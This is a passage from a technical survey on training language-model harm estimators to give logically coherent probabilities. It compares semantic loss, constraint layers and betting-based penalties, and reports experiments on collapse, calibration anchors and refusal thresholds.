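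The choice of target can create a contradiction. Suppose five wordings of H get the probabilities in the third set above, from 0.20 to 0.80, and the matching wordings of N get 0.80 to 0.20, so that each pair sums to 1. The skew-aware target is then 0.42 for both H and N, and the two targets sum to 0.83. Reversing the percentiles for harm estimates doesn't help if the developer reverses them for both questions, because each target is then 0.58 and they sum to 1.17. Training toward the mean would preserve the sum, since both targets would be 0.50, but the mean is one of the targets that made guards less accurate. None of the three targets depends on how the answer for H relates to the answers for the separate routes to injury, so the probabilities for a partition can be as inconsistent after training as before.

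## Training with logical rules through the semantic loss

Consistency training links different wordings of one question. Training a model on a rule about different questions, such as "exactly one of H and N is true", requires a loss that contains the rule. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived such a loss for any rule built from true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". This semantic loss rewards a model for being certain, so it is much better suited to facts that are definitely true or false than to harm estimates.

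### Calculating the loss

The semantic loss treats each probability as a biased coin that lands on "true" or "false". It flips all the coins independently and asks how likely the results are to satisfy the rule. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln Σ (over assignments x that satisfy the rule) Π (i true in x) p_i × Π (i false in x) (1 − p_i)

In the running example, the raw answers were 0.10 for H (serious injury), 0.09 and 0.06 for the two routes H1 and H2, and 0.85 for N (no serious injury). The rules allow three combinations of truth values:

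| Statements that are true | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| H and H1 | 0.10 × 0.09 × 0.94 × 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| H and H2 | 0.10 × 0.91 × 0.06 × 0.15 | 0.0008 |
| N | 0.90 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.85 | 0.6544 |

These sum to 0.6565, so the loss is 0.421.

Xu and colleagues listed properties that such a loss should have and proved that only this formula, up to a constant factor, has them all. Two ways of writing the same rule give the same loss, and a stricter rule never gives a lower one. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 that satisfy the rule have a loss of zero. In training, the developer multiplies the semantic loss by a weight w and adds the result to the model's ordinary loss.

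Logicians call the sum inside the logarithm a weighted model count, where a "model" is an assignment that makes the rule true and its weight is its probability. With n questions there are 2^n assignments. Computing the sum is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

Developers get around this by compiling each rule into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. With each letter standing for the model's probability, a circuit for the running example is:

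(1 − N) × H × [H1 × (1 − H2) + (1 − H1) × H2] + N × (1 − H) × (1 − H1) × (1 − H2)

This gives 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.1392 + 0.6544 = 0.6565, as before. The circuit works because each multiplication joins parts that share no questions, and each addition joins alternatives that cover the same questions and can't both be true. This lets one pass through the circuit give the exact answer, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

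Compiling a rule into a circuit is the hard step, but it happens only once because training reuses the circuit for every example. Some rules produce exponentially large circuits, but many useful ones don't. Compiling a rule about everyday facts and calculating its loss took only 2.5 milliseconds in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025).

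### The reward for certainty

A low semantic loss does not mean that a set of probabilities is coherent. The table gives the loss for several answers about H and N, under the rule that exactly one of them is true:

| H | N | Coherent? | Chance that the coins obey the rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.545 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | No, the sum is 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.151 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.905 | 0.100 |
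| 0.05 | 1.00 | No, the sum is 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The first pair is coherent but has the highest loss. Two independent coins that land on "true" with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70 break the rule 42% of the time, because they land on the same side. The incoherent pair below it has a lower loss only because its probabilities are closer to 0 and 1. With H fixed at 0.05, the loss is lower when N is 1.00 than when N has the coherent value of 0.95.

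Moving the four answers in the running example to the nearest coherent set (0.13, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.87) reduces the loss only from 0.421 to 0.410. The loss falls to zero if the answers change to 0, 0, 0 and 1, but also if they change to 1, 1, 0 and 0, which would mean that injury by the first route is certain. The loss does not indicate which of these sets is closer to the truth.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace this to the assumption that the answers are independent. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. A model that is unsure which lamp is on should be able to give each a probability of one half. With independent answers, however, it then gives a probability of one quarter to both being on. It can reach zero loss only by ruling out one of the lamps completely.

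They prove that the same holds for every rule. Independent answers have zero loss if and only if some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those answers alone guarantee that the rule holds. For H and N, only two isolated points, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have zero loss. The running example has three such points, one for each possible outcome, and a model can't move gradually between them without its loss rising.

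How strongly a rule pulls towards certainty depends on its form. "H1 and H2 can't both happen" has almost no effect when both are rare, since independent events with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.06 both happen only 0.5% of the time. Entailment has a more worrying effect. Suppose a model gives death a probability of 0.03 and "death or serious injury" a probability of 0.05. These estimates are coherent, but the loss is still 0.029. The model can reduce it by lowering the first estimate or raising the second, but a small change to the first reduces it about 30 times as much as the same change to the second. Training on this rule would therefore mostly push down the estimate for the worse harm.

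Xu and colleagues intended the semantic loss partly to make classifiers more certain, so that they could learn from unlabelled pictures by assigning each one to exactly one class. With only 100 labels, adding the loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% on handwritten digits and from 69.5% to 86.7% on pictures of clothing. Replacing it with a term that only penalises uncertainty gave 96.3% on the digits, so most of the gain there didn't require logic. Confidence is reasonable for a picture of a digit, because the picture nearly always shows a single right answer, but the text of a request usually doesn't reveal whether someone will be injured within a year.

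### Objections to the independence criticism

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute that independence is to blame. They argue that van Krieken and colleagues used only half of the loss, because they trained on examples that satisfy the rule and left out examples that break it. To test this, they represented each lamp by a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 and told the networks only whether the pair obeyed the traffic-light rule. The networks learned to read the individual digits almost perfectly when trained on both kinds of example. When trained only on pairs that obeyed the rule, they reported both lamps off for every input, even when both were on.

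Most harm rules have no negative examples to add. A picture can show two lamps that are both on, but no request leads both to a serious injury and to no serious injury. The experiment also doesn't test genuine uncertainty, because each picture shows a definite digit.

Their second objection is that the criticism doesn't apply as it stands when the semantic loss is added to an ordinary loss, as Xu and colleagues did. The ordinary loss keeps the answers from reaching 0 or 1, but the semantic loss still pushes them in that direction. Suppose a developer trains on requests with known outcomes, scores the answers for both H and N with the logarithmic loss (minus the log of the probability given to what happened), and adds the semantic loss with weight w. If 5% of requests of some kind lead to injury, the ordinary loss alone is lowest when H is 0.05, while the combined loss with w = 1 is lowest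 when H is about 0.025. For rare harms, the trained estimate is roughly the true rate divided by 1 + w, so even a weight of 0.1 would lower 0.05 to about 0.045.

The error can change decisions. With a true risk of 0.20 and w = 1, the trained estimate is about 0.107, so a system with a refusal threshold of 0.12 answers a request that it should refuse. H and N still sum to 1, so a coherence check would not detect the error. A calibration anchor doesn't prevent it, because the logarithmic loss in this example is already one.

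A third reply is that designers don't have to assume independence. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that several existing systems represent dependent statements, and that the results on uncertainty apply only where a designer imposes independence. A designer who asks a language model about H and N in separate calls and multiplies the answers is imposing independence.

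Removing the assumption allows a model to represent uncertainty correctly but doesn't ensure that it will. When van Krieken and colleagues gave a model one probability for each combination of lamps, training on the rule alone still tended to put nearly all the probability on one combination. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires found a similar result in a network with one output for each combination. One of the three permitted outputs received most of the probability for every pair of pictures that obeyed the rule, whether the red lamp, the green lamp or neither was on. This kind of training favours whichever permitted outcome starts with the highest probability. Adding a term that rewards uncertainty counteracts the drift but pulls the model towards equal probabilities. Those would be just as wrong for a harm with a true probability of 0.05, so the model has to learn the right figure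 from data about outcomes.

### Language models trained on facts and rules

Calanzone and colleagues applied the semantic loss to language models, using true-or-false statements. They asked a model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?", measured the probability of an affirmative answer, and calculated the loss for rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly".

Training on a rule alone can make a model less accurate. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains why with the rule that a daffodil is mortal if it is a flower. A model can satisfy this rule by denying that daffodils are flowers. The researchers therefore combined the rules with known facts. The constraint "A daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower it is mortal" is satisfied only if the model accepts both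 that a daffodil is a flower and that it is mortal.

Their first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and facts from the BeliefBank dataset. They trained the model on 796 facts about seven entities, each the "if" part of some rule, and held back 276 that appear only as a "then" part. The test used 12,636 facts about 85 entities and compared the method with ordinary training and with ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers with a solver. The F1 score measures how well the model picks out the true facts. Consistency is the share of rules the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose "if" part it labels true.

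| Method | F1 score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw without further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Macaw with ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the "if" facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss with the "if" facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary training on 75% of all the facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss on 75% of all the facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ordinary training on the "if" facts failed because about 90% of them were false and the model learned to call nearly everything false, so it is a weak baseline. The semantic loss also had more information, since a known fact and a rule together reveal whether a held-back fact is true. With 5% of the facts, training with the semantic loss scored 0.81 for F1 and 0.92 for consistency, against 0.72 and 0.82 for ordinary training. The advantage disappeared when ordinary training could use 75% of the facts directly. The method is therefore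 most useful when a developer has reliable rules but few labels.

The method transferred well to entities that weren't in the training data. Calanzone and colleagues suggest this is because the training and test facts were similar in meaning. The trained model answered the test questions faster than Macaw with ConCoRD (2,405 seconds versus 3,669) because it doesn't need a solver.

A second experiment compared different sets of rules using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In this table, consistency refers to the model's own answers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

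| Training | F1 score | Negation consistency | Implication consistency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary, on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 116.9 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 62.2 |
| Implication rules with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 67.2 |
| Both kinds together | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 62.2 |

Training on one kind of rule made the model less consistent with the other. After training on implications, the model scored 0.98 for factual accuracy but gave a statement and its negation the same verdict 99% of the time. Training on negations lowered implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.14. Training on both gave the best average across all the measures, better than that of a Llama 2 model ten times as large. Factual accuracy was lower, however, than with implications alone. A developer who trains a harm estimator on only some of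 its rules should therefore check whether it still follows the others.

Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training didn't hurt fluency. That conclusion is generous for Llama 2, whose perplexity rose by 19% with both kinds of rule, although ordinary training more than doubled it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept the same perplexity, while its average across the accuracy and consistency measures rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Perplexity was the only measure of general ability, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the models became worse at other tasks.

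The researchers also tested whether the gains transferred to new entities and to a different dataset. They trained Llama 2 on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 more specific entities. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42, but its consistency on reversed implications ("if it is not an animal, it is not a dog") fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Models trained on implications from BeliefBank were also more consistent on multi-step scientific explanations from a different dataset, but training on negations alone didn't help.

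All of these scores depend only on whether the model's answer was yes or no. A probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99, so the experiments could not detect the pull towards certainty. That pull would have done little damage for facts about albatrosses. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias the result.

### Rules about generated text

If a model writes its estimates in one response, each word depends on the words before it, so the answers are no longer independent. This makes the weighted model count much harder to compute. Even finding the probability that the tenth word is "safe" requires summing over every possible sequence of the first nine words.

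Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, approximate it in the neighbourhood of one generated text:

1. The model generates a text.
2. For each position, the software substitutes every possible word while keeping the rest fixed, and uses the model to calculate how likely each substitute is given the rest.
3. It treats these probabilities as independent and puts them through the rule's circuit.
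4. The loss is minus the logarithm of the result.

The computation required grows with the length of the text times the number of possible words. For a Sudoku with 81 cells and nine digits, the method uses 729 grids, counting the original once per cell. The method made models more accurate and more likely to follow the rules when solving Sudokus and finding shortest paths on maps. In a third test, a rule that banned a list of toxic words greatly reduced the toxicity of a language model's text, with almost no increase in perplexity.

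This version may have an advantage for harm estimates. Suppose a model writes a percentage for H and then one for N, and the rule requires them to sum to 100. The loss rewards certainty that the text obeys the rule instead of certainty about the injury. Both "5" followed by "95" and "30" followed by "70" can have zero loss if each number fully determines the other. Ahmed and colleagues tested this version on puzzles, paths and banned words, so it is unknown how well it would work for written probabilities.

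### Layers that satisfy the rules by construction

A penalty during training makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. An added final layer does, by setting the probability of every combination the rules forbid to zero and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. All the answers then come from one distribution, which makes them coherent.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 18 classification tasks. The table shows six of them, with human-written rules. The layer's outputs obeyed the rules in every case.

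| Task | Outputs obeying the rules: no penalty | With penalty | F1: no penalty | F1: penalty | F1: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual logic patterns | 19% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Sushi preference rankings | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Road scenes | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Photos in 100 classes | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
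| Routes on a map | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The penalty helped a great deal with the sushi rankings, but on the visual patterns and Sudoku, more than three quarters of outputs still broke the rules. A penalty's success on one set of rules is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. The layer guaranteed compliance. It was much more accurate than the penalty on the map routes but much less accurate on the photos. The Sudoku F1 scores varied widely between training runs, so the differences there may be due to chance.

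The two approaches also treat uncertainty differently, which matters more for harm estimates. Let q(y) be the probability that a network with independent answers gives to the outcome y that occurred, and let Z be the total probability it gives to all permitted combinations. The semantic loss is −ln Z. The training losses are:

penalty: −ln q(y) − w ln Z

layer: −ln (q(y) / Z) = −ln q(y) + ln Z

The penalty adds the semantic loss, while the layer subtracts it once. Subtracting it removes the reward for certainty, and the layer's expected loss is lowest when its outputs equal the true probabilities, if the network can represent them. It can for H and N, where the layer turns raw outputs of 0.187 and 0.813 into 0.05 and 0.95.

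The network has to learn with the layer in place. Applying the layer to the running example's four existing answers would give H a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.10, because the layer would treat the answers as independent pieces of evidence, most of them against injury, when they are four versions of the same judgement.

A wrong rule does more damage in a layer than as a penalty, because the network cannot learn to predict an outcome that the layer forbids. Bortolotti and colleagues also had language models write the rules. One of these rules permitted only 2% of the valid combinations on a second set of visual patterns, and the layer's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70. With the same rule as a penalty, the score fell by 0.05 compared with no penalty, and the share of outputs that obeyed the true rules fell from 66% to 43%. Rules that were too permissive usually did little damage, since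 the network could learn from the data to avoid the extra combinations. If the designer of a harm estimator is unsure whether two harms can occur together, it is safer to permit the combination.

### Harm estimates near 0.05

For a short, fixed list of harms, the simplest suitable design is a classifier with one output for each possible outcome, which in the running example are injury by the first route, injury by the second and no injury. A softmax makes the three probabilities sum to 1, and the software adds the first two to get H. Outputs of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95 give a harm estimate of 0.05, which agrees with every related answer. Training on outcomes with the ordinary logarithmic loss doesn't push this estimate towards zero. The designer should also include an outcome for injury by some other route, because otherwise the classifier must give it zero probability. Longer lists of overlapping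 harms need a compiled circuit.

The semantic loss is better suited to the settled factual questions behind a harm estimate, such as whether two chemicals produce a toxic gas when mixed. Most of these questions have a definite answer that a well-informed model should be nearly certain of. Calanzone and colleagues' results suggest that rules can help a model learn such answers from few labels.

Neither approach suits a general-purpose language model that estimates H and N in separate calls. A layer can't link answers that it doesn't compute together, and the semantic loss would distort them. Training such a model requires a penalty that is zero for every coherent set of answers, including 0.05 and 0.95. Losses based on guaranteed bets have this property.

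## Training against guaranteed betting losses

In a paper first circulated in February 2026, Andrews proposed using the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's estimates as a training penalty. Because the calculation needs no labels, developers can generate as much training material as they want. Andrews suggested having a second model write new questions based on the earlier results of the model being trained. Each question should also appear in several wordings, so that training penalises inconsistent answers. Andrews ran no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy and others have since trained models this way.

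### How the loss works

A training step has four parts:

1. The software draws a batch of linked questions, such as H (serious injury within a year), its negation N, and a second wording of H.
2. The model answers each question in a separate pass.
3. The software finds the bets that guarantee the largest profit at those prices, with a total stake of 1.
4. It multiplies the profit by a weight λ, adds the result to the model's ordinary loss and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

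For a pair of questions, the profit has a simple formula:

negation: profit = |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2

two wordings: profit = |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| / 2

P₁ and P₂ are the answers to the two wordings. With H at 0.10 and N at 0.85, the first formula gives the same 0.025 as the linear program. If a second wording of H gets 0.16, the bettor buys half a ticket at 0.10 and sells half at 0.16. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.03.

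For longer lists, the linear program gives the direction of training as well as the size of the penalty. Raising a ticket's price slightly reduces the profit in proportion to the number of those tickets the bettor buys. In the running example, the best bets are half a ticket on H and half on N. A training step therefore raises the answers for H and N but does not change the answers for the two routes to injury, although they also contradict H. The answers for the routes change only once other bets become more profitable. A developer can avoid this delay by penalising each small group of questions separately, as Dragonevskiy did with pairs.

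The betting loss's main advantage over the semantic loss is that it is zero for every coherent set of answers, however uncertain they are. Adding it to training on outcomes therefore doesn't push estimates of rare harms towards zero, whereas adding the semantic loss does. If 5% of requests lead to injury, the estimate for H stays at 0.05, because the ordinary loss is lowest when the answers for H and its negation are 0.05 and 0.95, which already sum to 1.

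The betting loss tends to preserve the more extreme of two contradictory answers, although it can't be used to tell which one is wrong. Suppose the network assigns H a probability of 0.01 and N a probability of 0.94. If plain gradient descent could adjust the log-odds of each answer separately, it would stop at about 0.017 and 0.983. H barely moves because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little when its log-odds change. This is only a rough guide, since real networks share weights between answers, but it suggests that a very low harm estimate may stay low through training whether or not it is right.

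Because the betting profit measures absolute gaps, training could also remove the contradictions among common harms and leave large relative ones among rare harms.

### Why more text does not remove wording gaps

Dragonevskiy proved that a model can learn to predict its training text perfectly and still give the same claim different probabilities when it is written in different styles. Suppose half the texts about a cleaning mixture come from safety manuals that call it dangerous, and half are forum posts that call it harmless. 80% of the manual texts are formal, and 80% of the forum posts are casual.

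A perfect predictor of this text has to use style as evidence about the author, so it gives "the mixture is dangerous" a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. In general, if each author uses their typical style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, these probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. A bettor who sells one ticket at the higher price and buys one at the lower keeps the difference, ρ, whether or not the mixture is dangerous. In this example the profit is 0.6, or 0.3 per unit of total stake.

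Training on more text of the same kind won't close the gap between 0.8 and 0.2, because it never compares the model's answers to one claim across two styles. It only teaches the model both figures more exactly. Closing the gap requires a loss that makes this comparison, such as the formula for two wordings. Tests within one style won't reveal the problem, since the probabilities of the claim and its negation sum to 1 in both styles.

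The theorem covers training to predict text. Chat models go through further training, which could narrow or widen the gaps, so the size of the gaps in a deployed model has to be measured.

### A measurement below its own threshold

Before training, Dragonevskiy measured four models and planned to stop if the median profit was below 0.05 in every model, because there would be too little incoherence to justify the project. The test used 600 sets of linked questions generated from templates. Some were about real capitals, mountains and rivers, and others about invented entities. The models answered in several formats, including Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions.

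| Model | Median profit, main rules | Median for negation, Russian | Median for negation, English | Mean for the same claim in both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

All four medians in the first column were below 0.05, so by the original criterion the project should have ended. But the other columns show incoherence that the combined median hid. The smallest model's negation profit was 0.472, out of a maximum of 0.5, which means it typically gave a claim and its negation nearly the same probability, close to 0 or 1.

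The 7B model contradicted itself mostly on facts it didn't know well. The median profit from betting against it was zero on capitals, but 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 on comparisons of river lengths. Harm estimates are probably more like these comparisons, because the model rarely knows the answer. Dragonevskiy found these patterns only after the main test had failed, so they were unconfirmed. Each later experiment had its own thresholds, written down before it began.

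### Collapse and the calibration anchor

The first training experiments used the 1.5B model. Every version trained on real-world facts from the templates, and some also used the betting loss, a calibration anchor or both. The betting loss covered only negations and pairs of formats. The last column of the table gives accuracy on questions that require a chain of comparisons, as in "A is older than B, and B is older than C".

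| Training | Runs | Negation profit (median) | Two-format profit (mean) | Fact accuracy | Chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.553 | 0.730 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.832 | 0.940 |
| Facts and bets | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.789 | 0.704 |
| Facts and anchor | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |
| Facts, anchor and bets | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.848 | 0.914 |

In the first experiment, the betting loss cut the negation profit from 0.237 to 0.003. One of the four runs kept its accuracy, with 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chains, but in two others accuracy on chains fell to chance.

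Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. Some models gave every claim a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the truth. Both satisfy the two formulas perfectly. With a refusal threshold of 0.12, a harm estimator with the first form of collapse would refuse every request, and the decisions of one with the second would depend little on the risk. Adding the partition rule would prevent the model from giving 0.5 to everything, since H and its two exclusive routes can't all have that probability, but it would still allow a model that always puts H at 0.

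The second experiment added a calibration anchor, the same kind of remedy that prevented collapse in the chest X-ray model. For each claim in the bets whose truth t was known (1 if true, 0 if false), the loss was

ordinary loss + 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²

The anchor scored negations against 1 − t and both wordings of a claim against the same t. It excluded claims about invented entities, because 0.5 is a reasonable answer for those. Every 200 steps, the software tested the model on separate questions and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence.

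With the anchor in place, the model stayed coherent and its fact accuracy was 0.848, compared with 0.832 for training on facts alone. Accuracy varied between runs by about 0.03, so coherence did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the result doesn't show that it improved accuracy either. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criteria, which was the minimum number Dragonevskiy had set. Of the remaining two, one had clearly deteriorated and the other narrowly missed the threshold for chain accuracy.

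The anchor should also work for uncertain harms. If 5% of a group of requests lead to injury, the average squared error is lowest when H is 0.05, and the betting loss then requires only that N be 0.95. But every anchored claim in these experiments was definitely true or false, so the experiments don't show whether a trained model would keep a well-calibrated estimate of 0.05.

### What the bets add to the anchor

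A third set of runs used the anchor without the bets to separate their effects. The anchor alone reduced the median negation profit from 0.282 to 0.118, as expected, since it trains the answers for a claim and its negation towards t and 1 − t. It did not improve agreement between formats. The profit from disagreement between formats was 0.137 with the anchor alone, compared with 0.116 for training on facts alone, and only the bets reduced it, to 0.041. A developer who trains a harm estimator on outcomes alone should therefore not expect it to become consistent across wordings.

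Training on facts alone made the model less coherent. The negation profit rose from 0.237 to 0.282, and the profit on transitivity, a rule that no version trained on, rose from 0.004 to 0.020. Adding the anchor and the bets lowered the transitivity profit to 0.0015.

Other rules improved less. In the first experiment, training on facts alone raised the average profit on conjunctions from 0.070 to 0.118, whereas training that also included the bets left it at 0.069. The bets prevented the increase but didn't fix the original incoherence. If a refusal system depends on a rule, it is safest to include that rule in the training bets.

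Dragonevskiy also compared training with moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent set. Moving the answers raised accuracy on negation pairs but lowered it on pairs of wordings.

### A learned bettor, a second model family and a larger model

The formulas require someone to list the linked questions in advance. Dragonevskiy tested whether a small network could find profitable bets on its own. For each batch, the network divided a budget among four genuine bets and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features, including word overlap and negation markers. By the end, it put 75% of its budget on genuine bets, up from about half.

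The model trained against this network was as coherent as one trained against the exact formulas, and its fact accuracy was 0.836. Its accuracy on chains was only 0.735 and varied widely between runs. A learned bettor can choose which contradictions to target, but calculating guaranteed profits still requires a correct list of rules to identify the genuine bets.

Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters from a different family, gave similar results over six runs:

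| Measure | Facts only | Facts, anchor and bets |
|---|---|---|
| Negation profit, median | 0.086 | below 0.0001 |
| Negation profit, mean | 0.221 | 0.076 |
| Two-format profit, mean | 0.125 | 0.061 |
| Fact accuracy | 0.776 | 0.822 |

After training, the probabilities of a typical claim and its negation summed almost exactly to 1, but the mean profit of 0.076 implies that the sum was off by 0.15 on average. A minority of questions must therefore have had large contradictions. If the harm estimates used for refusals behaved the same way, an operator who saw only the median would miss these contradictions.

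Dragonevskiy also tested Phi on a negation phrase that was not in the training data, "it is false that" instead of "it is not the case that". The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for training on facts alone, so most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase. The profit was still much higher than with the phrase used in training.

Training was less stable at 7 billion parameters. With the settings that had worked for the 1.5B model, the negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero and the two-format profit from 0.059 to 0.030. But in one of the four runs fact accuracy collapsed to 0.513, and another narrowly failed the stability test. Dragonevskiy then tried halving the weight on the bets and, separately, raising the anchor's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. All four runs with these changes were stable, with fact accuracy between 0.76 and 0.80. Two runs per setting are too few to show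 that either change works reliably, but the results suggest that the weights need retuning for each model.

All the trained models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and all the questions came from templates, so the experiments don't show whether the method works for frontier models or on free text. In larger models, overconfidence can also produce a low betting profit.

### Reinforcement learning on the same penalty

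Dragonevskiy's method reads probabilities from the model's first answer word, so the software can directly calculate how each weight affects the loss. This direct calculation isn't possible when a model reasons first and then writes "10%". Reinforcement learning can still train such a model because it needs only the size of the penalty, and it can use the betting profit as a negative reward.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, 2026) call their version Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. After a model's initial training, they penalise it when its answers to linked questions, drawn from four templates, allow a Dutch book. They compare this with fine-tuning on the Brier score, which uses labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. The betting penalty produced more coherent answers, both on questions like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

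A method that trains for coherence should score better on coherence, so the result on unfamiliar questions is more informative. It suggests that the model learned more than just the training templates. The comparison doesn't establish that betting penalties produce more accurate probabilities than the Brier score does.

Evidence is mixed on whether training for accuracy also improves coherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the same researchers found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. However, Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for correct forecasts. Its answers also became more coherent on the checks of Paleka and colleagues, though the reward didn't include coherence.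 Training on outcomes can therefore help, but it's not a dependable substitute for penalizing contradictions directly.

### Choosing which answer should move

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a different kind of consistency, between a model's descriptions of its own behaviour and its actions. The descriptions and actions come from separate sessions, and the reward depends on how well the description predicts the action. The developer can train only the descriptions, only the actions, or both.

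In one experiment, they taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model learned the correct figures for half of the coins, but for the rest it saw only sequences of flips. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a figure that matched its own flips, using 40 of the coins it had seen only as flips. If the model produced seven heads and three tails and stated the probability p, the reward was

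7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.7. On ten coins left out of this training, the stated figures explained 24% of the variation in the model's actual rates of heads before training and 64% after. Training with the correct figures for 90 coins did about as well, at 62%.

This reward has a single best answer because the flips stay fixed while the stated figure changes. Under the betting loss, both answers can change, so a model can satisfy it by answering 0.5 to every question. Using the answer to the most accurate wording of a harm question as a fixed target for the other wordings would prevent this, but it would also copy any errors in that answer.

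In the second experiment, Pres and colleagues had a model write rules for when it would refuse requests. When they trained the rules to match the model's behaviour, the share of refusals that another model could predict from the rules rose from 36% to 92%. Training the model's behaviour to match the rules reduced its failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Neither experiment tested whether the probabilities of related events were coherent.

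### The training objective of Scientist AI

LawZero's proposed predictor has an objective that demands more than coherence. Bengio and colleagues set it out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution over possible explanations of the world once it takes account of n records in a dataset. The loss J for a predictor Q must satisfy

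J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

The posterior is a single probability distribution, so a predictor that reaches the optimum is coherent. It also gives each claim the probability that follows from the starting distribution and the data. If the posterior probability of injury is 0.05, answers of 0.30 for H and 0.70 for N create no guaranteed betting loss, but the loss J is still positive. The posterior can still be wrong if there are too few data or the starting assumptions are bad.

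The paper gives these requirements for a loss but not a complete formula for one. It does specify that J should be a weighted average over many questions, with a guaranteed share of the weight on questions about harm.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so training has to approximate it indirectly. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record in the dataset, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. If the record is that someone claimed X, the statements must include X itself. When an explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the predictor's probabilities contradict one another, and the loss penalises this.

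This arrangement could also address the wording problem in Dragonevskiy's theorem. In the cleaning example, the dataset would record that the manual called the mixture dangerous and that the forum post called it harmless. Both records would be evidence on a single, separate question of whether the mixture is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn one meaning for such a question across paraphrases and translations, but they treat this as an assumption and recommend testing it.

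They also assume that training reaches the target, meaning that as training continues, the share of questions in use on which the predictor differs from the posterior by more than a shrinking margin falls to zero. From this they prove that confident errors become rare. If their definition is set to match a refusal threshold of 0.12, a confident error is a harm estimate below 0.06 when the posterior is above 0.12. They acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare questions. This is a serious limitation for refusals, since dangerous requests may also be rare.

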